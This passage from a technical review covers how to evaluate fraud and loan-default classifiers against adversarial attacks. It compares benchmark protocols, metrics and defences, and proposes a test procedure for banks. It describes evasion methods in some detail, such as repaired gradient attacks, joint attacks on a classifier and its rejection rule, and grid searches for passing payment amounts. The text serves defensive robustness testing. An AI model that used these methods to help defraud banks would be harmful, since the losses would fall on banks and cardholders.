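PR-AUC uses precision instead. A common way to calculate it is to sort the payments by fraud score and average the precision at the position of each fraud. If five payments rank as fraud, genuine, fraud, genuine, genuine, the two precisions are 1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. If an attack pushes the second fraud to the bottom, its precision becomes 2/5 and the average falls to 0.70. A random ranking scores roughly the share of frauds in the data, so a PR-AUC of 0.30 is far better than chance on the European card payments but only a little better on a dataset where a fifth of the records are positive.

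PR-AUC also averages over thresholds that no bank would use. Recall at a fixed alert rate better reflects how a bank works. Suppose investigators can review 2,000 of the million payments, and the 2,000 highest-scoring payments include 1,200 frauds, which gives a recall of 71%. If an attack pushes 1,000 of those frauds out of the top 2,000, genuine payments take their places and recall drops to 12%.

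Neither measure accounts for how much each fraud is worth. If every fraud in the first example is worth €100, the attack raises losses from €17,000 to €136,000. But if the thieves had to cut the 1,190 newly missed payments to €20 each to get them through, losses rise only to €40,800, although recall is 20% in both cases. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and noted only one that judged an attack by the money the bank lost.

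### Four ways to treat an impossible record

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with altered records that could not exist. Of the 53 studies, 44 considered feasibility in some form, but only 33 restricted which features the attacker could change, and 28 enforced relationships between features. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) used four public data sets to measure how much such choices affect the result.

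| Data | Records | Positive | Main validity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | One valid category per field, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, one valid loan term |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One valid category per field, permitted ranges |

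The loan data concern default rather than fraud, but they have the richest set of rules. The models are XGBoost, a neural network with two hidden layers, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack, CAPGD, is a version of PGD for tabular data and has full access to the neural network. It takes ten steps and can change each scaled feature by at most 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical feature.

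Zeng and colleagues ran this attack under four protocols:

- In the unconstrained protocol, the attack ignores the validity rules and every altered record counts.
- In the filtering protocol, the attack is the same, but a checker afterwards removes records that break a rule.
- In the repair protocol, the attack corrects the record after every step, so that the next step starts from the corrected version.
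- In the repair-and-mask protocol, the attack also uses a mutability mask.

If Δ is the change that the attack proposes, the repair protocol computes

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π_G( Proj_ε( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + Δ⁽ᵗ⁾, x ) )

Proj_ε keeps the record within the permitted distance of the original x, and Π_G then makes it satisfy the validity rules again. If the attack uses a mask m of ones and zeros, it first replaces Δ with m ⊙ Δ.

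For loans, Π_G recalculates the monthly instalment from the loan amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months T:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵀ / [(1 + r)ᵀ − 1]

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,000, the repair step recalculates the instalment as $298.93. Without this step, the instalment could stay at $332.14, and a simple check would reject the application before the model scored it. Because the repair comes last, the new instalment may fall slightly outside the limit ε.

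For categories, Π_G sets the largest value in a group of columns to 1 and the others to 0, so a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard becomes a Visa. Each column starts at 0 or 1, and the limit used here lets it move by at most 0.1, so the original category always keeps the largest value. The repaired attack can therefore never switch a payment to another category, although a real thief might well be able to use a different type of card.

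### Why the mask helped one attacker and stopped another

The next table gives the neural network's PR-AUC under attack and the number of feasible successes, which are attacks that changed the model's prediction with a record that obeyed all the rules. All figures are averages over three random seeds. Without an attack, PR-AUC was 0.433 on IEEE-CIS, 0.308 on the loan data and 0.626 on Sparkov.

| Data | Measure | Unconstrained | Filtering | Repair | Repair and mask |
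|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| IEEE-CIS | Feasible successes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Loans | PR-AUC | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Loans | Feasible successes | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | PR-AUC | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Sparkov | Feasible successes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering out invalid records after the attack leaves 3.7 working attacks, which might make the model look safe. An attack that follows the rules for valid records from the start finds 2,832.3 within the same limit. Filtering afterwards therefore measures how rarely an attack that ignores those rules happens to produce a valid record.

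The mask has opposite effects on the loans and on IEEE-CIS, and the share of changed predictions that came from feasible records helps explain why. On the loans, this share was 73.2% with repair alone, so the attack changed about 2,830 predictions in total. Adding the mask barely changed that total, but all the changed predictions then came from feasible records. Repair enforces the instalment formula, but records can still break other rules, such as the one that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. The mask probably prevents those violations by freezing the credit-bureau fields. The borrower still controls fields such as income and loan amount, and altering these was enough to change the model's prediction.

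On IEEE-CIS, the share was 47.4% with repair alone, which implies about 198 changed predictions. The mask reduced that number to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that much of the predictive information in these data is in features that the payment company controls, so an attacker who cannot change those features can do little to alter the prediction. A bank could use the same comparison to measure how much its own model depends on fields that a thief can set.

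PR-AUC doesn't show the difference between protocols on the loan data because it is already at its minimum. When a fifth of the records are positive, the worst possible ranking, with every defaulted loan below every repaid one, still scores about 0.11. Counts of feasible successes are also flawed because they include predictions that change in either direction, so some may be good loans that the model now rejects. Some changes to a record, such as asking for a smaller loan, may also make the new prediction correct.

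The filtered PR-AUC figures need particular care because almost no altered record was valid on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, which left almost nothing to score. The published figures for these datasets match the scores without an attack, which suggests that the calculation used the original record wherever the altered one was invalid.

### Rankings and defences under different protocols

Zeng and colleagues compared all three models using Square Attack, a random search that needs a model's scores but not its gradients. They ran it only with the unconstrained and filtering protocols. The figures are PR-AUC values.

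| Data | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtering | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Loans | Unconstrained | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Loans | Filtering | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | Filtering | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

Filtering reverses the ranking on IEEE-CIS. On the loans, the ensemble replaces XGBoost at the top, and on Sparkov the bottom two places change. However, the neural network's filtered scores are all within 0.003 of its scores without an attack, so the filtered ranking may mostly reflect how well the models perform when they are not attacked. Nobody has yet ranked these models against an attack that repairs its records, which is the comparison a bank would want.

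On the European card payments, XGBoost came first under both protocols, with a PR-AUC of 0.774. The HopSkipJump attack reduced this score to 0.002. HopSkipJump does not normally keep its changes within a fixed limit, so it may have made larger changes than such a limit would allow. Even so, the size of the drop makes the 0.774 poor evidence that XGBoost is robust.

The defence comparison used the repair-and-mask protocol on datasets that had validity rules. The European card payment data has no such rules, so the attack on it was unconstrained.

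| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three data sets with validity rules, and by far the most on the loan data. On IEEE-CIS, the gain of 0.041 is larger than the 0.021 that the undefended model lost under attack, so some of the gain must come from better performance without an attack. The training used the same limit on changes as the test, and earlier results with smooth encoders showed that a defence can fail badly once an attacker exceeds that limit.

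Clipping, or z-score input validation, caps numerical values at three standard deviations from the mean. It did little to stop this attack, which moves a value by only a tenth of a standard deviation and so rarely pushes it past the cap. Clipping made results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, probably because unusually large values help to identify fraud. The ensemble did very badly on the data with validity rules, but its figures are hard to interpret because CAPGD needs gradients, which the ensemble's decision trees don't provide.

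Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for very rare fraud. They took a 10% sample of each data set and tested on a fifth of it, which leaves only about ten frauds in the European test set. The neural network's PR-AUC there fell from 0.683 to 0.598 under attack, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2, so the fall could easily be due to chance. They split the training and test data randomly rather than by date. They recommend replacing the limit on scaled features with one based on money. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of €250, the present limit lets a thief change the amount by €25. None of the models was a VAE classifier or a one-class detector, so the benchmark is better evidence for its evaluation method than for any conclusion about those designs.

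### How TabularBench differs

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) covers more models but less financial data. It tests over 200 deep-learning models on botnet traffic, malware, phishing, survival in intensive care and Lending Club loans. Its attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then tries MOEVA, a slower genetic search, on the records where CAPGD failed. MOEVA searches for records that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

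The evaluation resembles the repair protocol more than the filtering one. As *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains, the original CAPGD converts each rule into a penalty that the attack can differentiate, and also repairs the record at every iteration. An earlier version in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) already had both parts:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = R( Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign( ∇L − Σᵢ ∇penaltyᵢ ) ) )

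Here R is the repair and η is the step size. For the rule a ≤ b, a suitable penalty is max(0, a − b), which is zero unless the record breaks the rule. The penalty steers the attack away from invalid records, so the repair has less to undo. Zeng and colleagues must have, in effect, switched off the penalty and the repair for their unconstrained and filtering protocols.

Simonetto and colleagues similarly found that, among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obey them. Adversarial training usually improved robustness, but not always. On the loan data, it raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer, and from 0.0% to 63.0% for a regularised network called RLN. For STG, a network that learns which features to use, it lowered accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 12.1%, and accuracy without an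 attack from 66.4% to 15.6%.

These figures are less suitable for fraud than PR-AUC. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only records from the class that an attacker wants to escape, such as rejected loan requests. Accuracy under attack is therefore close to recall at the model's own threshold, and a model that rejected every applicant would score 100%. The benchmark also leaves out decision trees, which many fraud teams use.

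### Counting the attacker's costs and profits

A limit on scaled features treats a change of device and a small change in amount as if they were the same sort of thing. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure changes by what they cost the attacker. They define the profit, or utility, of turning a record x into x* as

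u(x*) = g(x*) − c(x, x*)

where g is the gain if the attack succeeds and c is the cost of the changes. Suppose a thief needs to spend $20 on a different device to get a payment through. The profit on a $200 fraud is $180, while a $15 fraud loses $5. An evaluation with a fixed budget of $10 would report both payments as safe, even though the first is well worth the thief's trouble.

Their experiment on IEEE-CIS lets the attacker change the card type, email domain and device type. All three are categorical features, which the repaired attack in FraudBench can hardly change. Their attack is a greedy search that queries the model's scores. At each step, it makes the change that moves the score furthest towards "genuine" per dollar spent. On average across logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet, it succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no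 limit.

The average profit was about $10 to $125 per attack, depending on the model. Against TabNet, the search succeeded more often and at lower cost than an adapted PGD, and its changes cost only 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. The costs are the researchers' estimates, and the random baseline's accuracy of 50% suggests they balanced the classes. The dollar figures therefore do not apply to a bank's real traffic.

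Kireev and colleagues also propose a useful minimum standard for defences: a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change, so that no attack within the assumed limits can affect it. On IEEE-CIS, this model's accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 75.5% for the full model. Adversarial training against attackers with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that the simple model was the better choice. Training against a fixed budget also failed in some cases when the attacker sought profit, and on home-loan data it sometimes increased that profit. Setting a larger budget for more valuable records worked better.

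In these experiments the attacker does not change the amount, so the gain stays fixed. A card thief does change it, and success rates can then be misleading. *AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, simulated attacks on bank transfers, using nine algorithms against five supervised detectors. In the black-box tests against a random forest, the gradient-based attacks always evaded detection but stole at most €1.4 million. The attacks that used only the substitute model's output were caught more often but stole between €1.95 million and €3.8 million.

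The difference comes mainly from the substitute models. The gradient-based attacks needed a neural network, which wrongly flagged 1.78% of genuine transfers, compared with 0.13% for the XGBoost substitute used in the other attacks. The attacker submitted fewer transfers because the neural network was a stricter filter.

Biarese's results also show why detectors should be compared at equal false-alarm rates. In the black-box tests, the largest loss from an attack was about €233,000 with the bank's neural network and €3.8 million with XGBoost. But the neural network flagged 1.53% of genuine transfers, while XGBoost flagged only 0.15%. Lowering XGBoost's threshold to match the neural network's false-alarm rate would probably have reduced the losses.

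### A test procedure for VAE and one-class detectors

The following procedure assumes that a bank is testing its own detector with full access to it.

A robustness test should split the data by time. The bank trains the model on earlier payments, sets thresholds on a later period, and runs the attacks on frauds from a period after that. A random split would let the model learn from a card's future payments. The training data for a one-class detector should exclude frauds that investigators had confirmed by the training date but keep any still unconfirmed, since the bank would not have known to remove them.

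An evaluation should fix the false-alarm rate in advance for the whole system, because a classifier and a rejection rule that each flag 0.1% of genuine payments may together flag up to 0.2%. Estimating such a small rate takes a lot of data. With 100,000 genuine validation payments, a rate of 0.1% means about 100 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.08% and 0.12%. The threshold then stays the same for every attack and every defence setting.

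**An attack should change the payment and then recompute its features.** Lunghi and colleagues warn that payments which reproduce a chosen set of aggregated values are often extremely hard to find, or do not exist. In Biarese's framework, a gradient attack proposes new values for the amount and the time since the last transfer. The program converts these back to an ordinary amount and time, rebuilds the transfer, and recalculates all aggregated features from the customer's history before scoring it again. If a payment passes, it should enter the history before the next attempt.

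**Attack the classifier and the rejection rule together.** The deep Bayes break is the main reason to insist on this. Let w be the attacker's choices, such as the amount and time, and let x(w) be the complete record after recomputation. If F is the fraud score and R the rejection score, with thresholds τ_F and τ_R, the attack can minimise

max{ (F(x(w)) − τ_F)/σ_F , (R(x(w)) − τ_R)/σ_R }

Dividing the two scores by their spreads on genuine payments, σ_F and σ_R, stops either score from dominating. The payment passes if the result is zero or less. Suppose one choice gives −0.5 for the classifier and 0.8 for the rejection rule, and another gives −0.1 and −0.2. An attack on the classifier alone would select the first, which the rejection rule stops. The joint attack selects the second, which passes. For a one-class detector without a separate classifier, there is only one term.

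If the score depends on random latent codes, the attack should follow a gradient averaged over many draws of those codes, and the final test should use as many codes per score as the live system does. Scoring each altered fraud 100 times estimates the probability that it passes on a single attempt. The bank should score the unaltered frauds equally often, because some may also pass by chance.

Robustness tests should include attacks that need no gradient, which can be easier to run on card payments than on images. If an attacker controls only the amount and the hour, a grid of 1,000 amounts and 24 hours has 24,000 combinations, and a small model can score them all. The grid could still miss a narrow range of passing amounts between two grid points, and it grows quickly if the attacker can also choose among many merchants. The search almost always finds some tiny payment that passes, so the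 test should report the largest amount that does. This search assumes that the attacker knows the card's history. In a second test, the attacker should choose without seeing the aggregated features, as in FRAUD-RLA's threat model.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test whether an attack is strong enough by planting adversarial examples for it to find. They sample some points well inside the permitted region around an input and others on its edge, then keep the model's feature layers and train a new final layer to separate the two groups. The edge points are now adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none of them is too weak. The attacks originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test.

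For systems with a rejection rule, the rule must accept the edge points. In a second version of the test, the attack must instead find points that the rule rejects, which exposes attacks that don't account for the rule. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the test may be hard or impossible to adapt to classifiers based on generative likelihoods, which include deep Bayes. As a substitute, the bank can collect frauds for which the payment grid found a version that passes, then check how many of them the gradient attack also solves.

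Running each attack for longer is another simple check. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reports that raising gradient steps from 5 to 100 cut RLN's accuracy on phishing data from 12.2% to 7.9%, while STG's stayed at 58.0%. A flat result may reflect either robustness or gradient masking, so a different attack is a better next test than more steps.

A robustness evaluation should include PR-AUC and recall at the chosen alert rate, each with and without the attack, as well as the share of frauds that can feasibly be altered to evade the detector, and the money lost. Each measure should be reported with its uncertainty. If a detector catches half of the 400 frauds in a test set, the standard error of recall is 2.5 percentage points. With only ten frauds, it is about 16 points. Results at several attack limits, including some beyond the limit used in adversarial training, would show whether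 a defence fails suddenly as attacks get stronger.

### No adaptive test of a VAE fraud classifier

A search of the arXiv preprint server in December 2026 found no study that applies an adaptive attack to a VAE classifier on fraud data, but a single search could easily miss one, especially in a journal or thesis. The closest result was *A Generative Model based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier* (2020), which uses autoencoders to clean the inputs to ordinary classifiers. When the classifier was a neural network, its accuracy under attack was about 65% to 70% with a VAE and 96% to 99% with other autoencoders. The data have ten classes, none involving fraud, and the classifier is not generative.
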